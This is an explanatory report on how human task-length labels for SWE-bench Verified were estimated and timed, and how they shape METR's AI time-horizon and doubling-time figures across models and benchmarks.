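The annotators may have guessed too low because hindsight made the repairs look easier than they were. Their estimates may also have been about right for the engineer OpenAI asked them to imagine, who already knew the codebase a little, whereas a contract baseliner may have to learn it during the timed work. METR's paper describes the labels as meant to represent a maintainer with a lot of context, which implies more familiarity with the code than OpenAI's wording does.

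METR uses "context" to mean information that experienced insiders use but that is missing from the task description and that most outside experts don't have. For example, a maintainer may remember earlier bugs, know which file to open, and know whether a quick patch or a thorough repair would suit the project better.

The two longer tasks didn't overrun, which suggests that the annotators did not underestimate every task by the same factor. The time needed to find one's way around the code is closer to a fixed amount. An extra half hour turns a 5-minute repair into 35 minutes, but a two-hour repair into only two and a half hours. This explanation fits the six measured times, but so does hindsight, which should distort the estimates most where the patch is small. Separating the two explanations requires timing insiders and outsiders on the same work.

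### METR's own pull requests

METR did this on a small scale with five recent issues from one of its own repositories. It split one issue that contained two unrelated pieces of work, making six tasks. It recorded how long the repository's maintainers took and had contract baseliners attempt four of the six. It also ran three AI models from 2024 several times each. Nobody had screened the issues for clarity or for whether a program could test the result. Maintainers graded each solution by hand, as they would review a pull request: 1 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

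| Task | Maintainer (min) | Baseliner (min) | Ratio | Baseliner's score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a plotting step crashes | 5 | 81 | 16 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8: change how runs are weighted | 20 | 113 | about 5.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 | not tried | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 | 69 (slight variant) | 14 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
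| 10 | 20 | not tried | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11: comments in ten files | 5 | 93 | 18.6 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The baseliners took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The whole description of issue 8, for example, is one sentence saying that the "hierarchical bootstrapping" (a way to estimate uncertainty by resampling data) does not reweight runs. A maintainer knew at once which code this referred to and what was wrong with it. The baseliner spent almost two hours and still produced work that maintainers would have sent back, so the ratio of 5.5 for this issue understates the gap. Baseliners also had to learn or recall basics. METR quotes questions such as "what is DVC?", about a tool the repository uses.

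The gap is surprisingly steady when measured in minutes. The baseliners needed 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes more than the maintainers, whether the maintainer had taken 5 minutes or 20. This looks more like a fixed delay of an hour or so than a multiplier, and a fixed delay would matter less as tasks get longer. The 235-minute task would have been the obvious test, but no baseliner attempted it. A long task might also require an outsider to learn more of the codebase, so the delay may not stay at an hour.

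The gap in this experiment can't come from bad estimates, because nobody estimated anything. Lack of context alone can therefore make a five-minute repair take more than an hour, so the overruns on SWE-bench Verified don't prove the annotators right or wrong about the engineer they imagined. That engineer knows the code better than METR's baseliners but less well than its maintainers, and METR timed nobody with that level of familiarity.

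The experiment covers only one repository and four comparisons. The maintainers' times are all multiples of five, which suggests rounding. If the five minutes on issue 1 were really eight, the ratio would fall from 16 to 10. The times may also leave out some thinking, if a maintainer worked out the fix before starting to type.

METR may have better evidence about task times in SWE-bench itself. When it recruited four maintainers of SWE-bench projects to review AI-written fixes, it also asked them how long they would need to write each fix from scratch. Their answers are still estimates, but they come from people who know the code. METR's published analysis uses OpenAI's original labels for task length rather than these answers.

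### Whose hour predicts an agent's success

METR then compared the models' results with what each measure of length would predict. On its main set of tasks, where most lengths come from timed baseliners, o1 had a 50% time horizon of 39 minutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29 minutes and GPT-4o 9 minutes. Models reached 80% success on tasks four to six times shorter. If a repair that takes a maintainer five minutes were equivalent to a five-minute task in this set, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have solved it at least about 80% of the time.

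On the three tasks that took maintainers five minutes, the average scores were 0.58 for o1, 0.48 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.12 for GPT-4o. On the two that took them 20 minutes, every run of every model scored zero. These scores are well below what maintainer time predicts. Baseliners took 69 to 113 minutes on the same tasks, and at that length all three models should fail more often than they succeed, which is closer to what happened. The match isn't exact, since o1 did better on the easiest tasks than baseliner time predicts, and the scores include partial credit. METR describes the models' success rates as reasonably consistent with what baseliner times predict.

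The most striking case is Issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten Python files and which METR calls the simplest of the tasks for maintainers. The paper reports in its text that the models never succeeded in 30 runs, but its table of scores lists 31 runs and gives GPT-4o an average of 0.02 over 12 of them. A single score of 0.25 and eleven zeros would produce that average, so the claim of no successes holds, and at best one run came near an acceptable result.

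An agent starts a task much as a contractor does, with the issue and the code but no memory of the project. Newer evidence for this comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their repositories for five years on average. One developer said the AI often acted like a new contributor and chose the wrong place for an edit. Another said the model couldn't know about an odd case of backwards compatibility that made one line necessary. The AI tools of the time slowed the developers down more on issues of a kind they already knew well.

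But METR's baseliners were often unfamiliar with the tools and techniques in the codebase, while the models knew those and had trouble with the wider context of a real project. Baseliner time may therefore predict an agent's success on average but not on a particular task, such as one that is slow for an outsider only because they have to look up a tool that every model knows. One person's familiarity also varies from task to task. One of the maintainers in the trial estimated that his first time using Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when code changes, would have taken him three more hours without AI.

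The meaning of "a one-hour task" depends on who is doing it. In METR's main results, it usually means a task that takes a capable outsider an hour and is designed to need little context. In a company's planning, it usually means an hour for the company's own staff, who might do the outsider's one-hour job in a few minutes. An agent that can do one-hour tasks in METR's sense therefore can't necessarily do work that takes a maintainer an hour.

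The difference also affects whether using an agent saves any time. METR's maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to grade one submission. If a repair would have taken a maintainer five minutes, checking the agent's version uses up most of the possible saving, even when the agent is right, but for a four-hour repair the same check uses up very little of it.

METR believes that its baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens their times, but know less about the codebase than an average employee, which lengthens them. To limit this second effect, METR designed tasks that need little context, but SWE-bench tasks come from large projects with long histories.

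### How the stopwatch misleads

Even a measured time depends on which attempts count. METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean time of the successful attempts and ignores the failures. In HCAST, which supplies most of the tasks in METR's main set, 286 of about 460 attempts counted.

Suppose four engineers try a task. Two finish in an hour, and two give up after four hours. The recorded length is one hour, although most of the working time went into failed attempts. METR acknowledges that leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed.

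METR had reasons to leave failures out. Many baseliners failed because they lacked the expertise for a particular task or gave up for no clear reason, perhaps out of boredom. METR paid bonuses for success and for finishing faster than others, so baseliners could earn more by guessing quickly or by abandoning a difficult task for the next one. Under these conditions, a failure is weak evidence of how long the work takes. To illustrate the problem, METR calculated a 50% time horizon for its own baseliners, as if they were a model. The result was about an hour and a half, which METR considers artificially low, even though baseliners could be paid for up to eight hours on a task.

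Short tasks have the opposite problem. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit their answer. Such a task might contain only three minutes of actual work. Baseliners also spent over a quarter of their time relearning things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port.

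The two biases compress the range of task lengths by making short tasks look longer and long tasks look shorter. Reading time can account for part of the 26 minutes that one quick SWE-bench task took, but hardly for the times of 67 and 84 minutes. METR had no usable human time for 21 of the 169 tasks in its count, so it used its researchers' estimates, which were based on test runs and similar tasks.

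### How well developers forecast

People who estimate software work are usually too optimistic, but not by the amounts METR saw. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) puts the average overrun in software projects at about 30% and finds little change since the 1980s. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen) reports that 60–80% of projects overrun their planned effort or schedule, by 30–40% on average. It also notes that one widely cited consultancy report gives an average of 89%, far more than the other surveys.

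A 30% overrun would turn a 15-minute repair into one of about 20 minutes, so ordinary optimism is too small to explain a time of 67 or 84 minutes. The comparison is loose, though. A project consists of many tasks, and quick ones can make up for slow ones, so estimates for single repairs should miss by more.

Becker and colleagues asked the developers to predict how long each of 246 issues would take them with and without AI tools, then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each issue. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for issues with AI and 0.59 for those without, where the forecasts accounted for about a third of the variation in actual times. The developers could usually tell a long issue from a short one, but their forecast for any one issue was rough.

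Their average forecasts were much better, at least for work without AI. The issues took 2.0 hours on average, and those with AI took 34% longer than those without, before any adjustment for difficulty. This implies averages of roughly 100 minutes without AI and 135 with it. The developers had forecast 106 minutes without AI, which was close to the actual average, and 87 with it, which was far too low. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but after adjusting for difficulty, the researchers found that it had added 19%. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

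This is some evidence that context explains much of the gap on SWE-bench Verified. Developers who know a codebase can estimate their own short tasks without a large bias, whereas OpenAI's annotators were estimating how long a stranger would need. But these developers had also chosen the issues themselves and could decide when the work was good enough, which makes a forecast easier to meet.

*FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial modelling work, found a similar gap outside software. An experienced finance professional estimated that the tasks would take 12.5 hours on average, but the analysts who did them took more than 18, with individual times from 6.5 to 35 hours. The estimate was about 31% too low. The researchers attribute this partly to the estimator having imagined smooth work in a familiar routine, while the analysts had to follow somebody else's requirements. They also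 found that the times depended on familiarity with similar work as well as the complexity of the financial model.

### Estimating human time without timing anyone

Timing engineers is slow and expensive, and the simplest substitute is to ask a language model for an estimate. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro the description of each SWE-bench Verified task, along with examples of how long various kinds of work take, and asked how long an experienced engineer would need. The estimates were too close together to separate the longer time ranges well. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges with recorded human times, the two models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated how long people had taken.

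*AgentTime* (2026) asked models to predict both their own running time and the time a skilled professional would need. Anthropic's Fable predicted that the professional would take about four times as long as the model, and OpenAI's Sol predicted three times as long. The coding agents predicted that they would be no faster than people on short tasks and about ten times as fast on the longest. These ratios compare two predictions, so they don't show how accurate the human estimates are. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), models forecast only their own running time, and leading models' median forecasts were four to six times too long. GPT-5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.55 with the actual durations. The models tended to predict durations typical of a person for jobs they finished in a few seconds.

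Working time can also be estimated from the timestamps that a repository stores with every commit, or saved change. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) used them to estimate how long coding agents had spent building a piece of software. The researchers treated any gap of more than three hours between commits as a break and added up the remaining time, which gave 137 hours. A two-hour cutoff gave 106 hours and a four-hour cutoff gave 162. The highest total is about 50% higher than the lowest, though the researchers consider the result insensitive to the cutoff. The project had 373 commits, typically 13 minutes apart, but a small bug fix may have only one or two, and the timestamps don't capture any reading done before the first commit. The totals also measure the agents' active time, and the researchers had no independent record of human work to check them against.

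Liu and colleagues' own method infers human time from which models solve a task. It starts from item response theory, a technique that exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together:

P(success) = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. σ converts any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. The researchers fitted these values to results from many models on several benchmarks. They then compared b with the human times for METR's tasks and found that each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. This conversion let them estimate a human time for any task that enough models had attempted.

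Difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in human time on METR's tasks, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is a good fit, but the researchers used those same tasks to set the conversion from difficulty to time, and a high figure is easier to reach when tasks range from seconds to many hours. Cybench was a harder test because the researchers hadn't used its times to set the conversion. The method accounted for 45% of the variation on Cybench, and 92.3% of its estimates were between half and twice the recorded time. The researchers left out challenges that no model had solved, since the method can't produce a reliable difficulty estimate for them.

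On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates rose with each time label and matched the labels better than the language models' guesses did. But the labels' accuracy is itself in doubt, so this agreement can't show that either the estimates or the labels are accurate. The estimates cluster around 4 to 15 minutes, whereas annotators put most of the tasks above 15 minutes and METR's baseliners usually took longer than the labels indicated. One possible reason is that the models' training data included these public projects, making the repairs easier for the models than the length of the repairs would suggest.

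The method also treats whatever makes models fail as if it made the task take people longer. Its estimates for SWE-bench Verified go up to 64 hours, but some of the highest may be for tasks whose hidden tests reject good solutions, not tasks that take days of work. The method would give issue 11 in METR's repository a very long estimate, although a maintainer finished it in five minutes. Using such estimates to measure how long a task AI can handle is also circular, because each task's estimated length depends on whether AI could do it.

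## How the labels are turned into a time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the human task length at which it should succeed half the time. Calculating it requires the time each task takes a person, which SWE-bench Verified's labels roughly estimate, and the agent's result on each task. METR developed the method on its own tasks and then tried it on SWE-bench Verified as a check. Horizons grew about twice as fast on the benchmark as on METR's tasks, and the labels may explain much of the difference.

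### The curve behind the number

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of the METR paper that timed engineers on six SWE-bench tasks. For each agent, they fit a curve of this form:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the probability that the agent solves a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. σ turns any number into a probability, as in the formula from Liu and colleagues.

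If a task takes a person exactly as long as the agent's horizon, the two logarithms cancel out and σ(0) is 0.5. With natural logarithms, the same formula can be written without σ:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

An agent with a horizon of one hour and a β of 1 should solve 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that make the agent's record of passes and failures most likely.

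Because of the logarithms, only the ratio between two times matters, so going from 10 minutes to 20 lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from one hour to two. This fits METR's own tasks fairly well, since the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in how often models solve them.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, roughly a quarter as long, which corresponds to a β of about 1. A smaller β flattens the curve and moves the two horizons further apart.

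A model may solve some tasks at its 50% horizon every time and fail others every time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR keeps its current figures. METR counts only coherent pieces of work as tasks, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, an agent that completes all 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified has done 500 separate tasks rather than one very long one.

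### From four ranges to four numbers

The formula needs a single number for t, but each label covers a range. Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the two ends of the range, which is its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. For tasks labelled 15 minutes to 1 hour, that gives:

√(15 × 60) = 30 minutes

The highest range has no upper limit, so they set one at 16 hours. The lowest has no stated lower limit, but their figure of 3.9 minutes for that range implies that they used one minute.

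| Time label | Ends of the range | Number used for t | Average of METR's timed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 1 and 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 15 and 60 minutes | 30 minutes | none timed |
| 1 to 4 hours | 1 and 4 hours | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes |
| Over 4 hours | 4 and 16 hours | 480 minutes | none timed |

The 16-hour limit made no meaningful difference to METR's results, since it affects only three tasks. The one-minute limit matters more because the times for 194 tasks depend on it. A five-minute limit would have given a result of 8.7 minutes, more than twice the result with the one-minute limit.

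The 3.9 minutes comes from the conversion, not from any annotator's estimate. An annotator who expected a repair to take ten minutes would have chosen the lowest range, which the conversion turns into 3.9 minutes. The timed average of 32.9 minutes is 8.4 times the number METR used but only 2.2 times the upper limit of that range, so much of the gap comes from the conversion rather than the annotators' judgement.

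METR also reduces the weight of tasks that resemble one another. An agent that is good at Django will probably solve many of the Django tasks, so counting each as separate evidence would let one project dominate the result. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat each repository as a family and divide the weight of each task by the square root of the family's size. Larger repositories still count for more, but much less than in proportion to their number of tasks. A repository with 225 tasks, for example, has the same total weight as 15 unrelated tasks.

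### Six models on two sets of tasks

Kwa and colleagues applied this method to six models, using task-by-task results from the official SWE-bench results repository. The table compares the resulting 50% horizons with the same models' horizons on METR's own tasks.

| Model | METR's tasks (min) | SWE-bench Verified (min) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.42 | 0.83 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.56 | 1.18 | 7.2 |
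| GPT-4o | 9.17 | 5.96 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 18.22 | 5.91 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 28.98 | 16.88 | 1.7 |
| o1 | 39.21 | 51.21 | 0.8 |

The time horizon grew 62-fold (about 6 doublings) from Claude 3 Opus to o1 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with about 6-fold (2.6 doublings) on METR's tasks.

Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time on SWE-bench Verified at about 70 days. For 2024 models on METR's own tasks, the first version of the paper gives 104 days and the revised version gives 143. The choice of models has a large effect on such a short trend. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the six pairs above against release date gives a doubling time of about 70 days for SWE-bench Verified and about 155 for METR's tasks.

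The two shortest horizons on SWE-bench Verified are extrapolations, because no task in the fit is shorter than 3.9 minutes. Claude 3 Opus's horizon of 0.83 minutes means only that the model failed most of even the easiest tasks, so the curve had to be extended below that length to reach 50%. The two models with these horizons are also the oldest of the six, so they strongly affect the slope of the trend.

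The researchers suspect that errors in the labels explain the difference. METR's baseliners took about 8.4 times as long as the time used in the fit on the easiest tasks, which are near the weaker models' horizons, but only 1.1 times as long on the longer tasks, which are closer to the stronger models' horizons. If those errors are typical, SWE-bench Verified should understate the horizon about eightfold for the weakest models and hardly at all for the strongest. The ratios in the table run from 7.8 down to 0.8, which matches this pattern well.

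Other explanations would produce a similar pattern. The results come from different combinations of model and scaffold, and the later models may have had better scaffolds. Newer models may also have seen more of these public repairs in training. Either would lengthen their horizons on SWE-bench Verified without affecting METR's private tasks. Direct measurements support the label explanation, but they cover only six tasks.

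METR (2026) refitted the curves in March for a study of 95 of the tasks. The horizons were about 4 minutes for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 31 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35 for Claude Opus 4, 39 for GPT-5 and 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This would put Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, level with o1 from December 2024, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a much stronger coding model. The second analysis used runs by Epoch AI, whose scores tend to be lower than those developers report, and it did not weight tasks by repository. Differences in method can evidently shift a horizon as much as nine months of progress does.

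Although o1 had a longer time horizon on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's own tasks, GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's tasks, 3.5 times its horizon on SWE-bench Verified. Labels that are too short only for easy tasks can't explain this reversal. METR considers the newer SWE-bench Verified estimates less stable than those from its own suite because the benchmark covers a narrower range of task lengths.

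### How uneven label errors change the trend

Labels can be inaccurate without distorting the doubling time. If every task took three times as long as its label says, every horizon would triple, but the time between doublings would stay the same. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in their trend than in any single horizon because an unusually easy task suite raises the estimates for all models together.

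This doesn't help when the errors depend on task length. As an illustration, suppose a weak model solves exactly half of the easiest tasks, so its horizon equals whatever time those tasks take. A year later, a stronger model has a horizon of 97 minutes. If the easiest tasks take 3.9 minutes, the growth is:

log₂(97 ÷ 3.9) ≈ 4.6 doublings, or one every 79 days

If they take 32.9 minutes, as METR's timed attempts suggest, the same two models give:

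log₂(97 ÷ 32.9) ≈ 1.6 doublings, or one every 234 days

Changing only the time assigned to the easiest tasks makes progress look three times as fast, even though the two models and the number of tasks each solved stay the same.

The second figure is too uncertain to use as a corrected doubling time, because METR timed only four of the easiest tasks. A typical time of 6 minutes, near the low end of the range consistent with those four attempts, would give a doubling time of 91 days, and 15 minutes would give 136 days. The example also keeps the stronger model's horizon fixed, but in a real fit, changing t for 194 tasks would change that model's curve too.

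METR also couldn't simply replace 3.9 minutes with 32.9. Tasks labelled 15 minutes to an hour count as 30 minutes, so the tasks labelled quickest would become slightly longer than those in the next range up. There are no timings for that next range, so the right adjustment for it is unknown. Correcting the trend would require timing a good sample of tasks from each range.

### Comparing horizons across benchmarks

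In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across nine benchmarks to check whether its results were specific to its own tasks. It reports similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons themselves differ. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

A two-hour horizon therefore means little without the name of the task set. The similar trends are better evidence of exponential growth in AI abilities across many fields than of the doubling time in any one field. The SWE-bench Verified result shows that an exponential trend can still have the wrong slope.

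Most benchmarks don't include human times measured the way METR measures them, so such a comparison needs extra assumptions. Liu and colleagues criticise METR's cross-domain work for relying on benchmark-specific rules of thumb and strong assumptions about how tasks are structured. They expect both to become more fragile as benchmarks grow more varied and open-ended.

Their own method estimates a task's human time from which models solve it, without using the SWE-bench labels. From results on METR's tasks, SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks, they found that the best models of 2025 had 50% horizons of roughly 1 to 2.5 hours. At 80% success, even the most recent models were largely limited to tasks of under an hour. The 50% horizon doubled about every 6 months, which is close to METR's long-run figure of 212 days and much slower than the 70 days calculated from the labels.

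Liu and colleagues' result is only partly independent support for METR's trend, though they present it as independent. They used METR's human times to convert difficulty into minutes, and they justify the form of that conversion partly by METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. An error in METR's human times would carry over into their results. Still, their agreement with METR on the pace suggests that the very short doubling time on SWE-bench Verified comes from the labels or the choice of models rather than from unusually fast progress.

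### Reading a horizon off the overall score

The methods above require data on which tasks an agent solved. Announcements of new models usually give only the percentage solved, and several people have tried to convert that directly into a time horizon.

An April 2026 post on an online forum used Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to estimate a 50% horizon of 34.4 hours, compared with 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 80.8%. The estimated 80% horizons were 11 hours for Mythos Preview and 1.9 hours for Opus 4.6.

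The conversion assumes values for everything except the time horizon, h. The author used the average steepness of the curves METR had fitted to recent models, and estimated the spread of task lengths from the timestamps of saved code changes, with a correction for pauses. With those values fixed, only one value of h gives the reported score.

The author distrusted the result and had never published the method. SWE-bench Verified seemed to saturate well below 100%, because some tasks can't be passed fairly. If nobody knows where that ceiling is, the missing 6.1% could be mostly tasks too hard for the model or mostly broken tasks, and the horizon could be almost anything. Other readers raised further doubts. The two models came out about two months apart, so the estimate implied a doubling every 24 days, while METR's latest figure was over four months. The estimate also put the 80% horizon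 at about a third of the 50% horizon, while METR's ratio has typically been a fifth or a sixth.

The table shows how much the assumptions matter. It gives the horizon at which the formula's average success rate over all 500 tasks equals the score, calculated from the number of tasks with each label and METR's four values of t.

| Score | β = 1 | β = 0.6 | β = 1, with 4% of tasks impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
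| 80.8% | 1.6 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 93.9% | 6.9 hours | 35 hours | 21 hours |
| 95.5% | 9.8 hours | 61 hours | 95 hours |

Both slopes are realistic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a β of about 1. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.5 put its 80% horizon at about a tenth of its 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.6. The 4% is illustrative and assumes that impossible tasks are equally common at every length. The highest figure is little more than twice the lowest at a score of 80.8%, but nearly ten times the lowest at 95.5%, the score of Claude Mythos 5. The forum estimate of 6 hours for 80.8% is above all three figures in its row, presumably because the timestamps gave longer task lengths than the labels do.

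A second approach skips the curve and compares scores directly with METR's measured horizons. In 2025, another forum user did this for six models and found that the logarithm of the horizon rose steadily as the logarithm of the failure rate fell. The fit accounted for 96% of the variation. It predicted a horizon of 110 minutes for a score of 72.7%, and 6 to 6.5 hours for 85%. Extended to 93.9%, the same line would give around 40 hours.

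A close fit to six models released within about a year doesn't show that the pattern will last, and later results soon cast doubt on it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, so any conversion from score to horizon would give them nearly the same horizon. But METR measured horizons of about 5 hours for the first and about 12 hours for the second. The newer model had improved in ways that the benchmark could no longer measure.

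Combining several benchmarks avoids depending on one score, but the combined estimate can shift when a new model's scores are added. A forum analysis from February 2026 used ten benchmarks to predict METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and at first put the Claude model well ahead. Adding one newly released model's scores reversed the order, mainly because it changed the estimated difficulty of two of the benchmarks. METR later found that the Claude model's horizon was about twice as long as the GPT model's.

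### Where the tasks run out

A time horizon is a measurement only if the agent attempted enough tasks of about that length. A horizon longer than those tasks is an extrapolation, which assumes that success keeps falling along the same curve. On SWE-bench Verified, 455 of the 500 tasks count as 30 minutes or less, 42 count as two hours and three count as eight hours. If an agent solves well over half of the two-hour tasks, only the three eight-hour tasks can help locate its horizon.

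Adding long tasks is the direct remedy. METR (2026) expanded its own suite from 14 to 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and reports that this considerably narrowed the uncertainty for recent models. It still describes measurements above 16 hours with the larger suite as unreliable. On SWE-bench Verified, a horizon of 34 hours is more than four times the largest value of t available from the labels.

When an agent solves nearly everything, its horizon depends heavily on a few failures among short tasks. Suppose an agent solves 98% of the tasks that count as 3.9 minutes and 93% of those that count as 30 minutes. A curve through those two points falls to 50% at about 28 hours. If the agent fails two more of the easiest tasks, its success rate there drops to 97%, the curve becomes flatter, and the horizon rises to about 189 hours even though the agent has done worse. In a full fit, the 45 longer tasks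 would limit this swing, but a couple of broken tests among the easy tasks could still move the horizon by many hours.

METR's own suite has a milder form of the same problem. Until March 2026, its fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty term that pulled the estimates away from the best fit. According to METR, removing the term shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and such fitting choices matter more as models solve more of the suite. METR (2026), a note by a main author of the original paper, also warns that many readers overstate how precise the horizons are.

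For a strong agent, the labels can at best give a lower bound on the time horizon. If the agent solves most of the 42 tasks labelled 1 to 4 hours, its horizon on this benchmark is probably above two hours, but the three tasks labelled over 4 hours are too few to distinguish a horizon of 4 hours from one of 40.

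## What scores say about the tasks labelled over an hour

An overall score on SWE-bench Verified must be above 91% to prove that an agent solved any of the 45 tasks labelled as taking over an hour. Until early 2026, every announced score was below that level. Results broken down by time label are more informative, and they show that the best models of 2026 solve nearly all 45. Anthropic scored the long tasks separately to test whether its models could do "2–8 hour" software work, but stopped reporting the results while its models were still just short of the pass mark.

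### The fewest long tasks a score allows

The smallest number of long tasks that an agent can have solved is whatever the 455 shorter ones can't account for:

fewest long tasks solved = 500 × score − 455

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, which is 404 tasks. All of them could be short, so the minimum number of long tasks it solved is zero. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, an average of 469.5 tasks per run, so it must have solved an average of at least 14.5 long tasks. The minimum is 20 for Fable 5, which scored 95%, and 22.5 for Mythos 5, which scored 95.5%. An agent has to score more than 95.5% for the overall score alone to prove that it solved most of the long tasks.

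The maximum number of these tasks that an agent could have solved is almost useless, because it is 45 for any agent that scores at least 9%. Opus 4.6's score is compatible with every number from 0 to 45.

The minimum also assumes that the model solved every shorter task, which no model has done. If Mythos Preview solved 97% of them, or about 441, it must have solved about 28 long tasks to reach its score. For each percentage point lost on the shorter tasks, a model must solve four or five more long tasks to get the same score, but nobody can work out from the overall score how many of each it solved.

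### Pass rates by time label

Vals AI published the split for 88 entries, most of them different models, before it archived the benchmark as saturated. Nearly all of the models ran in the same minimal scaffold. Every overall score corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which suggests one run per entry. The table shows nine of the results as of 1 September 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

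| Model | Overall | Under 15 min | 15 min to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours | Over 4 hours | Long tasks solved (of 45) | Fewest the score allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 33.6% | 46% | 28% | 14% | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% | 1 of 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 90% | 75% | 43% | 1 of 3 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.6% | 87% | 79% | 50% | 1 of 3 | 22 | 0 |
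| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.6% | 84% | 77% | 76% | 2 of 3 | 34 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% | 2 of 3 | 33 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 96% | 95% | 93% | 3 of 3 | 42 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 96.4% | 97% | 95% | 100% | 3 of 3 | 45 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% | 3 of 3 | 41 | 30 |

The actual numbers are far above the minimum. Opus 4.8 could have reached its score without solving any long task, but it solved 33.

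Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash have the same overall score, but Sonnet 5 solved 34 of the tasks labelled over an hour and Gemini solved 22. Gemini made up the difference on shorter tasks. Any conversion from overall score to time horizon would give both models the same horizon, even though their success changes with task length in very different ways.

Among weaker models, success falls steeply as the labels get longer. GPT-5 solved 84% of the quickest tasks and 26% of those labelled 1 to 4 hours. This modestly supports the labels, because the annotators estimated the times without seeing how these models would do.

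Among the strongest models, that pattern has nearly disappeared. Fable 5's success rate differs by only three points between the quickest tasks and those labelled 1 to 4 hours, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did better on the long tasks than on the short ones. A curve fitted to DeepSeek's results would slope upwards, so it would not fall to 50% at any task length. DeepSeek's perfect record on the long tasks also needs an explanation, because Aggarwal and Hu's two models classified the tests for 26 of those 45 tasks as ones that would reject a reasonable fix.

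Fable 5's success rate was 67 percentage points higher than GPT-5's on the tasks labelled 1 to 4 hours, and 30 points higher on those labelled 15 minutes to 1 hour. The overall score hides most of the progress on long tasks because there are so few of them. Fable 5 solved 130 more tasks than GPT-5, of which 30 were long tasks and nearly 80 were in the 15-minutes-to-1-hour range, which contains more than half of all the tasks. Vals AI finds the clearest differences between models in that range, which is true of their effect on the overall score but not of the success rates.

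### Anthropic's hard subset

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the safeguards a model needs to what the model can do. Until 2026 it included a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of 2-to-8-hour software engineering tasks without help. By the time its models reached that checkpoint, Anthropic aimed to have met or nearly met a stricter security standard, and to have worked out in more detail how still more capable models could be dangerous.

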